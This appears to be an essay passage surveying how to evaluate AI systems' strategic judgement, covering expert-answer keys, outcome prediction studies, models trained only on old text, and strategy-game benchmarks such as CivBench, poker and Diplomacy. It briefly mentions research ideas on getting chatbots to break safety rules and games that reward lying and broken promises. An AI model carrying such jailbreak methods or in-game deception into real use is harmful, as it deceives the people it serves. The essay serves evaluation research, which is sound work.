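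A simulated panel also looks more certain than it should. When Barrett's study was repeated, personas running on one model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the facilitator's summary, personas on one model differed by only 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. The human experts in Barrett's study also converged, but much less. Replacing all five persona descriptions with that of a skilled general forecaster changed the malware estimates by no more than 3 points.

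Five simulated advisers who all recommend Poland are therefore much closer to one opinion than to five. Lorenz and Fritz advise judging how uncertain an answer is by how widely the estimates vary before the simulated discussion and how much different underlying models disagree.

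## How can a test credit a model for seeing what experts missed?

When a test uses experts' judgements as the answer key, a model that repeats the experts' mistakes scores higher than one that corrects them. Suppose a panel answers ten yes-or-no questions about foreign launches, such as whether a local rival will cut its prices. Five years later, the evaluator learns that the panel got two wrong and checks how three models had answered.

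| Model | Matches the panel | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| A, which copies the panel | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| B, which departs from the panel only on its two mistakes | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| C, which departs from the panel on two questions it got right | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

An expert-prediction test ranks Model A first, although Model B would have been the better adviser. It also gives Models B and C the same score, even though B got everything right and C did worse than the panel.

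### What agreement can still show

Low agreement with experts can still reveal a bad model. The panel got two of these ten questions wrong, so a model that disagrees with the panel can be right on at most two of the disagreements. If it matches only five of the panel's answers, it has at most seven right, against the panel's eight. In general, if a panel gets *e* yes-or-no questions wrong and a model disagrees with it on more than 2*e* questions, the model must be less accurate than the panel. A firm can therefore use the test to screen out incompetent systems.

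If the model in this example disagrees with the panel four times or fewer, it may be as good as the panel or better, but the score doesn't show which. Applying the rule also requires knowing how many mistakes the panel made. Evaluators usually don't know this, because if they did, they would already have a better answer key.

The test can rank models correctly above that limit if their mistakes are independent of the panel's. If the panel is right 80 per cent of the time, a model that is right 90 per cent of the time would match 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 per cent of the panel's answers, and one that is right 60 per cent of the time would match 56 per cent. But language models learn from text that experts and their readers wrote, so they probably share many of the experts' mistakes. A model that made exactly the same mistakes as the panel would match 100 per cent of its answers, while a perfect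 model would match only 80 per cent.

Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, warns that developers who train or select models on human judgement may end up with a model that merely approximates it. He suggests checking for this by varying the quality of the judgements. On that principle, a developer could train a model on experts' hurried ratings and compare its ratings with those the experts gave after rechecking their work. If the model's ratings match the hurried ones wherever the two sets differ, it has learned the experts' mistakes. This check can't find mistakes that careful experts also make.

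### Predicting results that experts also tried to predict

Because a panel of experts can be wrong, predictions can be scored against experimental results instead. Experts and a model separately predict an experiment's result, and the model gets credit wherever it is right and the experts are wrong. In 2024, the cognitive scientist Bradley Love and colleagues asked neuroscientists and language models to tell a paper's real abstract from a copy with altered results. The models were right 81 per cent of the time on average, and the neuroscientists 63 per cent. Later studies used questions closer to the decisions researchers face.

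Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether experts and AI systems could predict which of two AI research ideas would work better. A question might describe two ways of getting a chatbot to break its safety rules, and the winner was whichever did better on more benchmarks. They recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics, who judged 45 pairs of ideas. The researchers' majority vote was right on 22 pairs, or 48.9 per cent, slightly worse than tossing a coin. An AI system, which combined a search tool for older papers with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 trained further on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs, was right on 29, or 64.4 per cent.

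An expert-prediction test would have reversed this ranking. If the evaluator had used the panel's majority vote as the answer key, the AI system could have scored at most 38 out of 45, while a copy of the panel would have scored 45. Individual researchers agreed with the majority 75.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 69 per cent for five people tossing coins. The coin-tossing figure is that high because each person's vote helps to decide the majority. An evaluator who made this comparison would have distrusted the panel before any results arrived.

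The system's lead over the panel is only seven pairs, and some of it may be luck. Its lead over the best researcher in each topic, whom Wen and colleagues picked with hindsight, is two pairs. It scored 77 per cent on the full set of 1,585 pairs, but no experts attempted the full set. GPT-4.1 without the extra training scored about 52 per cent, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did similarly or slightly better. Those two models' scores may still reflect a little knowledge, because models saw each pair in both orders and earned the mark only if they chose the correct idea both times. Independent random guesses would earn it a quarter of the time.

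Published papers usually report that their new idea won, so a system might learn to pick whichever idea looks newer. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found similar accuracy whether or not the newer idea had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas also had little effect on accuracy. The harder problem is applying this method to strategy, because the system needed thousands of past contests with known winners and nobody has 6,000 matched pairs of market entries. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes the same approach with smaller models and 11,488 pairs, again in a field where public leaderboards record which ideas won.

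Models did less well in the natural sciences. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) turned physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 2025 into 405 questions, each describing an experiment and asking for its outcome. Fifteen models without web search got between 14 and 26 per cent right, while experts answering in their own sub-fields got about 20 per cent. Two-fifths of the questions offered three or four options, so random guessing on those alone would score roughly 10 to 13 per cent on the whole test.

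The experts, however, knew which of their predictions to trust. They were right about 5 per cent of the time on questions that they considered impossible to answer without running the experiment, and about 80 per cent of the time on those that they considered very feasible. Given their overall score, at most about a fifth of the questions can have been in the very feasible group. The models' accuracy stayed near 20 per cent however confident they said they were. An adviser who is usually wrong but knows when he is right is useful to a board, because it can act on his confident answers and commission research on the rest. The models also did better on questions that the experts considered feasible. The test included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced.

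Models may judge their own reliability better in other fields. For *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), an economist gave models the plans that researchers register before an experiment and asked how large the effects would be. The 3,068 effects came from 39 papers that appeared after the models' training data ended. The forecasts clearly beat two simple rules, predicting no effect and predicting the average effect in other papers, but these rules are easier to beat than an economist. The models also gave a range for each effect. These ranges contained the true figure about as often as they should have, and they were wider for effects that were harder to predict.

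The best evidence of models outdoing experts on social questions comes from a 2024 study described in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025). GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative strength of effects in many social science experiments, often more reliably than experts. Some of the experiments were unpublished, so the model can't have been recalling their results. Later work on economic field experiments found weaknesses in models' predictions where gender, ethnicity or social norms were involved.

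Some researchers have models play an experiment's participants instead of asking the models for a forecast. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) warns that simulated participants can give lifelike answers and still react wrongly to the change being tested. In its data, attitudes were only weakly related to behaviour among real people but much more strongly related among simulated ones. A bicycle maker that surveyed simulated Poles might therefore overestimate how many of the people who like electric bicycles intend to buy one.

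Advice usually concerns a particular case, and experts predicted the outcomes of particular cases better than models did in *Edustories* (2026). Given real classroom cases, both had to predict whether what the teacher did failed, worked for a short time or worked in the long term. Education experts were right between 57.3 and 64.2 per cent of the time and models between 45.7 and 58.0. The best model, Qwen-3-30B, is much smaller than the leading commercial systems, so the gap may not be a good guide to how those would perform. The models' typical mistake was to confuse short-term with long-term success, which would matter a great deal to a firm deciding whether to accept three years of losses.

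People also beat a model in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), where both received the same information about 100 scientific advances. The people were better at judging whether each advance would happen, by what method and when. But the model was GPT-4o, from 2024, and many of the advances had already happened. Participants were supposed to skip any they recognised, so the result depends partly on their honesty and memory.

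### Rediscovering unpublished research

Experiments can't settle most questions of strategy, but people who study such a question for years still learn things about it. An evaluator can use their findings as a test if they were never published. Greenblatt gives the example of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, two organisations that study dangers from advanced AI. He thinks their unpublished research may resemble the hardest-to-check work that people will want from AI. The evaluator would give a model the question and the researchers' starting material, and see whether it reproduced their findings or improved on them.

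An archive can also show what the researchers believed at the start. If they spent a year on an approach before discovering a fatal flaw, a model that identifies the flaw on the first day has found something the experts missed at that stage. A bicycle maker could build a small test like this from its own files, using the confidential memo that recommended entering Hungary and the review its managers wrote after the launch failed.

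Greenblatt reports no trial of his proposal. Another part of the study by Wen and colleagues comes closest to one. They obtained 35 unreleased research projects that researchers had carried out for an earlier study, some of them based on AI-generated ideas. Their system picked the better idea 63.6 per cent of the time. The figure is imprecise because there were so few projects, and choosing between finished ideas is easier than producing one.

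The objection about experts' errors applies again in conceptual work, because the researchers who wrote the archive also decide what counts as a finding. If they made a mistake, a model that avoids it loses marks unless they recognise that it was right. Archives are also unrepresentative, since people leave work unpublished because it failed, seemed dangerous or was never finished. They are hard to keep secret too, because researchers mention their ideas in talks and conversations, others publish the same ideas independently, and an evaluator who sends the files to a commercial model has shown them to its developer.

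### Models that know only the past

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a test for artificial general intelligence. Developers would train a language model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein presented in 1915. This design is useful for testing judgement because graders could check the model's answer against what physicists later learned, and so give full credit for an idea that nearly every expert of 1911 would have rejected.

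In one version of this test, a developer would train a model on text from 2005 or earlier and ask it how people should prepare for advanced AI. Judges would then look for ideas that make sense in retrospect. They would need to limit the number of ideas, because a thousand ideas would include some that look prophetic. They should also rate proposals that people made in 2005, mixed in with the model's, without knowing which are which. This test is still only a suggestion, but several teams have built models with much earlier cutoffs.

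Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 to see whether it could arrive at relativity and quantum mechanics. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on a report in *Nature*, Hla told the model about puzzling observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the modern idea of light quanta, but it mostly failed, producing plausible period language without connecting the phenomena. Hla had even given it the thought experiment about a lift that helped Einstein towards general relativity. If the model had succeeded, some of the credit would have belonged to Hla for knowing which hint to give.

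In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model, trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931. To test how well it predicts the future, they measured the probability it assigned to short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. It assigned lower probabilities to events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. Unfamiliar names and words may explain some of this drop, so the measure is only a rough guide to foresight.

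They also trained a model with the same design on modern web pages. Models like talkie came close to modern ones in understanding language and handling numbers, but did worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 closed about half the overall gap. When the researchers showed talkie examples of computer programs, which did not exist in 1930, it wrote some correct new ones, all of them single lines or small changes to the examples. In one case, it turned a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus.

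Keeping later knowledge out of talkie proved difficult. It can reproduce some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, probably because old books carry modern introductions and libraries record some dates wrongly. The quality of the text is also poor, because computers transcribe it from scans. Training on conventional machine transcriptions is only 30 per cent as efficient as training on human ones, or 70 per cent after simple cleaning. More accurate AI transcription tools sometimes insert modern facts. Talkie's training in conversation was also partly modern, because a version of Claude graded its replies.

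Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, addressed this last problem by using only vocabulary found in historical sources in the replies their model learned from. The model, TypewriterLM, is about half the size of talkie and learned from 54 billion tokens. They also built a set of 2,344 historical events to test whether a model knows about events before its cutoff but not after it. Because a leaked fact looks just like a good prediction, anyone who wants to credit a historical model with foresight needs a check like this.

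The failures of these models are weak evidence about what a stronger one could do. Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models can derive consequences from Einstein's assumptions but are structurally incapable of the leap that produced them, because Einstein had too little data to generalise from. The failures of a model that struggles to write a two-line program can't confirm that. But in May 2026 an AI system disproved an eighty-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to 张, the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called this a real conceptual advance, though one that drew on ideas already in the literature. The result shows that AI can find ideas that experts missed when a proof can confirm them, but it is still unclear whether AI can do so from a handful of odd observations.

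Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Such a model would be far weaker than the systems people now ask for advice. A 2005 cutoff would allow much more text, including the early web, but people edit web pages without changing the date. Good ideas from a model with a 2005 cutoff would show that its training method can produce foresight, but a board would have to assume that the same holds for the product it uses, which was trained on different data.

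### Storing advice for later judges

An evaluator who can't grade strategic advice today can save it to be graded later. She would collect one recommendation from a model and another from experts, each with its reasons and the probabilities of its main assumptions, then date and seal them so that nobody could edit them. Years later, judges who knew much more would grade both without being told which was which. They could prefer the model's recommendation even if every expert at the time had disagreed with it.

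The judges would need to read only the cases in which the model and the panel disagreed. Suppose the two give yes-or-no recommendations on 100 decisions and differ on 20. If the judges prefer the model's answer in 15 of those, that is fairly strong evidence for the model, because luck alone would produce 15 or more about 2 per cent of the time. This calculation assumes that the decisions are independent. If all 20 depended on whether interest rates fall, the evidence would be closer to that from one decision than from 20.

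If the judge will be a future AI system, the parties don't have to set a date and could wait until there is one they all trust. But a judge built from the tested model's successors might share that model's blind spots, and would then reward mistakes it would make itself. Using judges from several developers, and some human judges, would reduce that risk.

Hindsight could still lead a judge to mark down good advice that failed through bad luck. The evaluator could ask for two grades, the first based only on what anyone could have known when the model wrote the memo, and the second given after the judge learns the outcome. If the firm stayed out of Poland, the second grade would have to rely on what happened to similar firms that entered the market.

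This method is also still a proposal, and a ten-year trial of today's models would not produce results until 2036. An evaluator could do a trial run sooner by asking several judges to grade memos that consultants wrote in 2016. If the judges disagreed about those memos, the evaluator would have little reason to expect a clear verdict on today's advice in 2036.

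## What do strategy games measure?

Strategy games avoid the main weakness of expert panels. The rules determine who won, so a player who finds a move that every expert overlooked gets full credit for it. But it is harder to tell which abilities the winner has shown.

### What makes a game strategic

Four features make a game resemble the decisions that strategists face. Some information is hidden, so players must estimate what they can't see. Rivals adapt, so a move that worked once may fail the next time. Consequences are delayed, which makes it hard to judge a move when it is made. And players must trade present strength against future strength, as when a ruler pays for a granary while a neighbour builds an army. The usual test games have these features to different degrees.

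| Game | Hidden information | Rivals | Delay | Present against future strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | None | One | Dozens of moves | Giving up a piece now for a better position later |
| Two-player poker | The opponent's cards | One | A few rounds of betting | Slight; a bluff now affects whether the opponent believes later bets |
| Diplomacy | Other players' private messages and coming orders | Six | Several game years | Breaking a promise gains territory but costs trust |
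| Risk | Very little | Several | Several turns | Conquering more territory leaves each border thinner |
| Civilization | Unexplored land and much of what rivals own and plan | Several | Up to hundreds of turns | Paying for armies or for growth |

Poker and Risk also add luck, through cards and dice. The table describes the rules, but a particular test may be easier than the rules suggest. For example, rivals can adapt in Civilization, but the built-in opponents follow a program and adapt much less than a person would.

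### One turn of Civilization

In *Civilization VI*, each player founds cities, explores, trades and fights, and can win in six ways, including by conquest or by completing a space programme. *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) connected language models to the game through a harness with 76 tools, which are commands that the model can call. Of these, 27 report on the state of the game. Most of the others act on it, for instance by moving a unit, choosing what a city builds or proposing a trade. Ordinary program code turns the game's data into text, but only the data that the model requests, so the model has to call tools to get the scores and the map, which a person sees at a glance.

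In the researchers' worked example, the model leads Scythia and is on turn 87 of 330. It first calls the overview tool, which shows that Scythia has 156 gold and is second with 198 points, behind Babylon with 245 and ahead of France and Korea. The model then lists its units and finds a barbarian warrior close to its horse archer. It reasons that the warrior threatens an unprotected settler and that the archer can shoot from a distance without being hurt. It calls the unit tool with the archer's number, the word "attack" and the warrior's coordinates. The harness estimates about 45 points of damage, then carries out the attack, which does 47 and leaves the warrior with 53 of its 100 health points.

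After dealing with its other units and cities, the model ends the turn and writes a diary entry under five headings. It records the fight, notes Babylon's lead and predicts that Babylon will offer friendship. It plans to finish off the warrior on turn 88 and found a city on turn 89. The fifth heading is for tool problems, and there are none. A full game takes hundreds of these turns and thousands of tool calls.

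Four models played 23 complete games in April 2026 and won three. Claude Opus 4.6 won two of its eight games, Gemini 3.1 Pro won one of six, GPT-5.4 won none of eight, and Kimi K2.5 lost its only game. All three wins were science victories in the easier of two scenarios, played on the fourth of the game's eight difficulty levels. The other scenario allowed only a military victory, and the models lost all four games they played in it. This is far too few games to rank the models, so Andrews and colleagues concentrate on how the models lost.

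One common failure was not checking whether a rival was close to winning. The researchers gave every model a guide of more than 200 lines that advised checking every 20 turns, but the models checked only once every 30 to 75 turns. In all 20 defeats, the tool for this check would have shown the danger at least 20 turns before the end, and in eight of them the model never called it during that time. Calling it might not have prevented those eight defeats, since in the other 12 the model called it and still lost.

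The models also often failed to carry out their own plans. The researchers took 142 specific commitments from the diaries and checked whether the model fulfilled each within ten turns, giving half a mark for partial fulfilment. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48 per cent, GPT-5.4 63 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 66 per cent. The neglected plans included founding a second city and checking on rivals' progress. Allowing 20 turns instead of ten raised the combined score only from 58 to 63 per cent.

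This measure can't distinguish forgetting a plan from sensibly dropping it, and CivBench has no human score for comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 kept the fewest commitments yet won the most games, but it won only two, which is weak evidence. Still, the finding makes it harder to draw conclusions about judgement, because the final score doesn't separate bad decisions from failures of execution, such as correctly deciding to found a city and then forgetting to do it.

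### A hand of poker

The poker variant that researchers use most is two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player holds two private cards, and five shared cards appear in stages. The players bet at every stage, and a player wins by having the better hand at the end or by persuading the opponent to give up. Good players use the opponent's bets to estimate which cards the opponent holds, and try not to reveal their own.

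*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with language models. The test ran on a public platform where models play one another, owned by Kaggle, a Google company that runs data science competitions. At each decision in a poker hand, the software running the game gives the model its seat, its cards, the shared cards, each player's chip count and every bet so far. It also provides a full record of the earlier hands in the same series of 100, including cards the opponent never had to show, so that the model can learn the opponent's habits. The instructions are to maximise expected winnings and to depart from a balanced strategy only to exploit a weakness. The model returns its reasoning and one action, such as a raise to a certain amount. If the action is illegal, the model gets one more try before the software checks or folds for it.

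Ten models played 900,000 hands of poker. The researchers measured winnings per 100 hands in big blinds, a compulsory bet used as the unit. GPT-5.2 won 46.6 and was the only model to beat every opponent. OpenAI's older o3 won 29.7 and Grok 4 won 27.1. At the bottom, Gemini 3 Pro lost 15.2 and GPT-5 mini lost 94.9. Newer models have replaced nearly all of these.

Models sometimes make mistakes as basic as misreading their cards. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, had models play poker against a superhuman program, GTO Wizard AI, and read the reasoning behind their moves. The best model, GPT-5.3, misread its own cards in about 2 per cent of hands, usually by confusing two cards of the same suit with two of different suits. Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, describe a worse case. Claude Opus 4.6 held a four when two more fours were on the table, but its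 reasoning described a king and a queen and concluded that it had nothing.

Other mistakes are strategic. Before any shared cards appeared, GPT-5.3 answered a raise with a second raise only when it held one of the very best hands, so an observant opponent could fold each time it did. Li and colleagues point out that models can explain the relevant principles fluently when asked, and suggest that models struggle to choose which one applies to the hand in play. Similarly, models playing Civilization wrote reasonable plans but did not follow them.

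### Promises and lies

Diplomacy adds negotiation. According to the rules summary in *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026), seven players command military units, and the first to control 18 supply centres wins. Players can send one another private messages before each round of orders. A unit can rarely advance alone, so players need allies, but allies don't have to keep their promises.

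The best-known AI system for Diplomacy is Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022 and which played at human level. It combined a language model with a separate planning system that predicted what the other players would do and chose Cicero's moves. The language model wrote messages to fit those moves. Cicero's success is therefore little evidence of how well a language model can plan by itself.

Meta built another system, Diplodocus, for the version of the game without messages. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Zijlstra, a professional player, recalls a game in which Diplodocus, playing Italy, moved early into one of Austria's home centres. People would often treat that as an act of war, but Diplodocus finished in an extremely strong position. The move would probably have scored poorly on an expert-prediction test.

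*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tested general language models with no special training in Diplomacy. Each model played France in 20 games. In every phase, it had three rounds of messages and then submitted its orders. The harness tracked France's relationship with each power on a scale from −2 (enemy) to 2 (ally). Larger models did better on average, but the game engine rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of all orders because they broke the rules. OpenAI's o3 typically built a large army while staying on good terms with its neighbours.

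The researchers then repeated the test for o3 and Kimi K2 without messages, and o3 scored 3.1 points more, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. Its lead with messages was only 0.65 points, which could easily be due to chance. Promises to other players may have restrained o3 when messages were allowed. With so few games, the change in its lead may also be partly luck.

A newer and much larger test of persuasion uses Werewolf, another of the games in Game Arena. Two of the eight players are secretly werewolves, who eliminate a player each night. Each day the surviving players talk, then vote to eliminate a suspect. Among the villagers, the Seer can learn other players' identities and the Doctor can protect people. The harness shows each model only the events its role allows it to see. The model reasons privately and then speaks or votes.

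The two sides don't have equal chances of winning, so a model's raw win rate depends partly on the roles it is assigned. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore used more than 31,000 games to estimate each model's contribution in each role. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash ranked highest and did well on both sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast hurt their team's chances when they played the Seer, perhaps because they couldn't share what they knew without attracting suspicion.

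The models' rankings differ substantially between these games, which suggests that the games don't all measure one strategic ability. Gemini 3 Pro was first in chess and Werewolf but eighth of ten in poker, while GPT-5.2 was first in poker and fourth in chess. Calling a model "good at strategy games" therefore means little without naming the games.

### Turning games into scores

The simplest score is the win rate, but how good a given rate is depends on the number of players. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a language model trained specially for Diplomacy without messages. The model won 22.3 per cent of its games when it played one power against six copies of another program. Seven equal players would each win about 14 per cent, so the model did better than an equal share, although the same rate would be poor in a two-player game.

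Win rates are also noisy. If a model wins 12 of 20 games against a single opponent, its observed win rate is 60 per cent, but at 95 per cent confidence its true rate could be anywhere from about 39 to 78 per cent. The model might be clearly stronger than its opponent or somewhat weaker. Halving that range takes roughly four times as many games. In CivBench, each game takes two to eight hours and costs 31 to 229 dollars in fees, so 100 games with one model could cost more than 20,000 dollars.

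Evaluators can learn more from each game by removing the effect of luck. In Game Arena's poker, two models play every series of deals twice and swap cards the second time, so neither gets better cards overall. Provost and colleagues use AIVAT, a statistical method that estimates how much of a result came from chance and subtracts it. This gives the same precision with a tenth of the hands.

Evaluators can also run fewer matches between models that are obviously unequal. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Lanctot, 2026) describes a scheduler that assigns more matches to pairs whose ranking is still in doubt. Across ten games, it cut the number of matches by about 62 per cent.

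When many models play one another, evaluators often summarise the results as Elo ratings, a system that began in chess. The difference between two players' ratings determines the score that the stronger one should expect, with a draw counting as half a win:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where *d* is the stronger player's lead.

A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 76 per cent. The 12 wins in 20 games correspond to a lead of about 70 points, but the uncertainty ranges from 80 points behind to about 220 ahead.

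In Game Arena's chess, Gemini 3 Pro is rated 1325 and o3 is rated 1009, so Gemini should score about 86 per cent against o3. These ratings can't be compared with human players' ratings, because the researchers set the weakest model's rating at zero and measured the others from there.

Elo also assumes that a single number can describe each player's strength, which isn't always true. GPT-5 mini finished last in poker by a wide margin, yet it won 65 per cent of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro, the opposite of what Elo ratings would predict.

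Evaluators can also score single decisions. For chess, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player, to estimate each side's chance of winning throughout the game. A move that cuts a player's chance from 60 to 40 per cent is a serious mistake, even if the opponent later blunders and loses. The researchers found that the models were roughly level in the opening, but the gaps between them widened in the middle of the game, when weaker models also attempted more illegal moves.

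Scoring each decision yields dozens of measurements per game instead of one, and it separates good choices from lucky results. But it requires a program that plays much better than the models being tested. Evaluators have such programs for chess and poker, but not for Civilization or for assessing a promise made in Diplomacy.

### How much of the score comes from the harness?

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (Ekne, May 2026) reports a test in which four models played Risk. Each turn, a model had 90 seconds to plan, 15 to place its troops and 90 to attack. The first to hold 65 per cent of the territories won. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 20 of the 32 games, GPT-5.1 six, Claude Opus 4.7 four and Kimi K2.6 two. Four equally good players would produce a result this lopsided less than once in 50,000 sets of 32 games.

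Ekne then separated planning from execution. Four models wrote plans, and a cheaper and faster model, Gemini 3 Flash, carried them all out. Over another 32 games, Claude Opus 4.7's plans won ten, Gemini 3.1 Pro's and GPT-5.5's won eight each, and Kimi K2.6's won six. This is about the spread that chance would produce if all four models planned equally well.

Ekne concludes that much of Gemini's earlier lead came from how the whole system performed, including its speed and its success in turning a plan into a series of attacks. That is plausible, but the second result doesn't prove that the four models plan equally well. Thirty-two games could be too few to detect a moderate difference, and Gemini 3 Flash may have been unable to use the details that made one plan better than another. OpenAI's entry also changed between the two tests.

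Another clue from the first test is that Gemini's written plans mentioned the final goal 58.5 per cent of the time, while no other model's did so more than 3.1 per cent. A harness that repeated the goal every turn might have narrowed the gap, but Ekne didn't try this.

*SAGA* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept the model the same and changed the harness, testing six planning systems in CivRealm, which is built on an open-source game in the style of Civilization. The paper's own system, also called SAGA, performed best. It describes the map in words and writes a separate plan for each area of government.

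*RTSGAMEBENCH* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) compares four harnesses in *Beyond All Reason*, a war game in which all sides act at the same time. The paper's own harness lets the model command groups of units and keeps a memory of earlier events. The game pauses while the model generates a response, so slow models aren't at a disadvantage.

Li and colleagues wrote a library of poker advice covering about 60 betting situations. For each decision, ordinary code selects the relevant advice and removes unsuitable actions, and the model chooses from the remaining actions.

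In each game, the same model did far better with one harness than with another.

| Test | Model | Lower result | Higher result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivRealm, average score | Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 35.4 | 60.7 |
| *Beyond All Reason*, duels won against the easiest opponent | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 17% | 100% |
| Poker against GTO Wizard AI, big blinds per 100 hands | GPT-5.5 | −13.2 | −5.7 |
| Poker against GTO Wizard AI, big blinds per 100 hands | Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | −8.0 |

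Some of these gaps may be exaggerated, because Kim and colleagues designed their own harness for this game but adapted the three rival harnesses from tests on another. In CivRealm, SAGA's lead in total score over its two closest rivals could have been due to chance. Its clearest advantage was in buildings, where it averaged 16.3 and the next best averaged 7.5.

Jin and colleagues attribute that advantage to planning each area separately. They argue that a model that plans everything in a single answer neglects slow investments, such as granaries and marketplaces, when an army approaches. But SAGA also had the highest military score, so it may have built a larger economy that could support both an army and these investments. In one comparison, the planning system mattered more than the model. GPT-4o-mini is much weaker than Doubao-Seed-1.8, but it averaged 51.2 with SAGA, more than Doubao-Seed-1.8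 averaged with any of the other five systems.

A game score therefore measures a model and a harness together. That is fine for someone who intends to use the same combination, but someone who wants to assess the model's judgement needs to know what the harness contributes. Supplying a readable map removes an obstacle that has little to do with strategy, so the higher score is probably fairer. But experienced players wrote the poker library, and it rules out bad moves in advance, so part of the improvement reflects their judgement.

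### Memorised play and weak opponents

A model may also have read about the game. Books and websites contain millions of chess games and a lot of advice about Civilization, and a player can follow a well-known opening without understanding it. In Game Arena, the models overwhelmingly chose one chess opening, the Sicilian Defence. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore ran a second competition in which each game began from one of 20 common openings. The overall ranking hardly changed, so the Sicilian was not the main reason for the models' results. But all 20 openings are famous, and the models may have read about them too.

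Inventing a new game is a stricter remedy. *LLMs Suck at Deep Thinking Part 3*, an amateur experiment, paired chess, Go and Connect 4 with three new games of similar complexity. Four OpenAI models, a team of human beginners and a program that moved at random played one another once in each game. GPT-5 scored 13 out of 15 points in the classic games and 14 in the new ones. GPT-4.1 scored 4.5 in the classic games and 9.5 in the new ones.

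Familiarity with the classic games gave the models no visible advantage, although the experimenter had predicted one. But the scores are relative, and the humans fell from 14 points in the classic games to 9.5 in the new ones, which left more points for the models. With only one game between each pair, luck may also have strongly affected the results.

GPT-3.5 Turbo finished below the random player. Without that comparison, a reader might have taken the model's few wins as a sign of some skill. CivBench has no such baseline, so nobody knows how a simple program using the same 76 tools would have done.

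Evaluators can also change the rules of an existing game. Welfare Diplomacy, a variant from 2023, gives players points every year for controlling more supply centres than they have military units, and the player with the most territory doesn't automatically win. A player who has memorised advice on conquest would have to reconsider how large an army to keep. Kim and colleagues go further with a system in which AI agents design, program and test new scenarios on request. But even a new game becomes familiar if a model can play it repeatedly. When Jin and colleagues let SAGA carry lessons from one game to the next, its score rose from 57 to 90 over five games on the same map, so some of the gain may come from knowing that map.

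Weak opponents can also distort a league's rankings, because a model can finish high by beating the worst players heavily. Grok 4 came third in Game Arena's poker although it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It won 90 per cent of its matches against GPT-5 mini, whose losses raised the other models' results by an average of about 10.5 big blinds per 100 hands.

Grok 4 lost 60 big blinds per 100 hands against GTO Wizard AI, while a player who always folds loses about 65. The league used different prompts and different amounts of chips from this test, so the results aren't strictly comparable. Still, third place in the league clearly didn't mean that Grok 4 played poker well.

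A fixed reference opponent solves part of this problem. Its strength doesn't change when the other models do, so results from different years can be compared. Against GTO Wizard AI, GPT-4 lost 136 big blinds per 100 hands, while GPT-5.3, released less than three years later, lost 16. For comparison, a strong professional wins about 5 per 100 hands against ordinary opposition.

Kim and colleagues tested eight models against the built-in opponents of *Beyond All Reason* at three fixed difficulty levels, and had people play through the same interface. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best of the models, won all its duels at the easiest level, 43 per cent at the middle level and 30 per cent at the hardest. The humans won every duel. Against three opponents, Gemini won 20 per cent of its games at the easiest level, while the humans won all of theirs at that level and 70 per cent at the hardest. The models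 had most trouble when they had to deal with several rivals or cooperate with an ally, which a duel doesn't test.

Kim and colleagues also built short scenarios that each emphasise one demand, such as managing resources or defending several places at once. Grok 4.6 generally matched or beat Gemini 3.7 Flash at meeting production targets and attacking a fortified base, but did worse at defending against successive attacks. An evaluator could learn more about a model's weaknesses from results like these than from its league position, though the weaknesses may not carry over to business simulations or real decisions.

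A superhuman reference opponent still doesn't expose every fault in a model's play. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random will break even in the long run, even against someone who always chooses rock. To do better, the player has to notice the habit and choose paper. GTO Wizard AI plays a nearly unbeatable strategy but doesn't adjust to its opponent, so Provost and colleagues accept that it can't detect this kind of predictability. They want to add opponent modelling so that the benchmark can measure how much a model loses once a rival has learned its habits.

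## Does skill in games and simulations carry over to real decisions?

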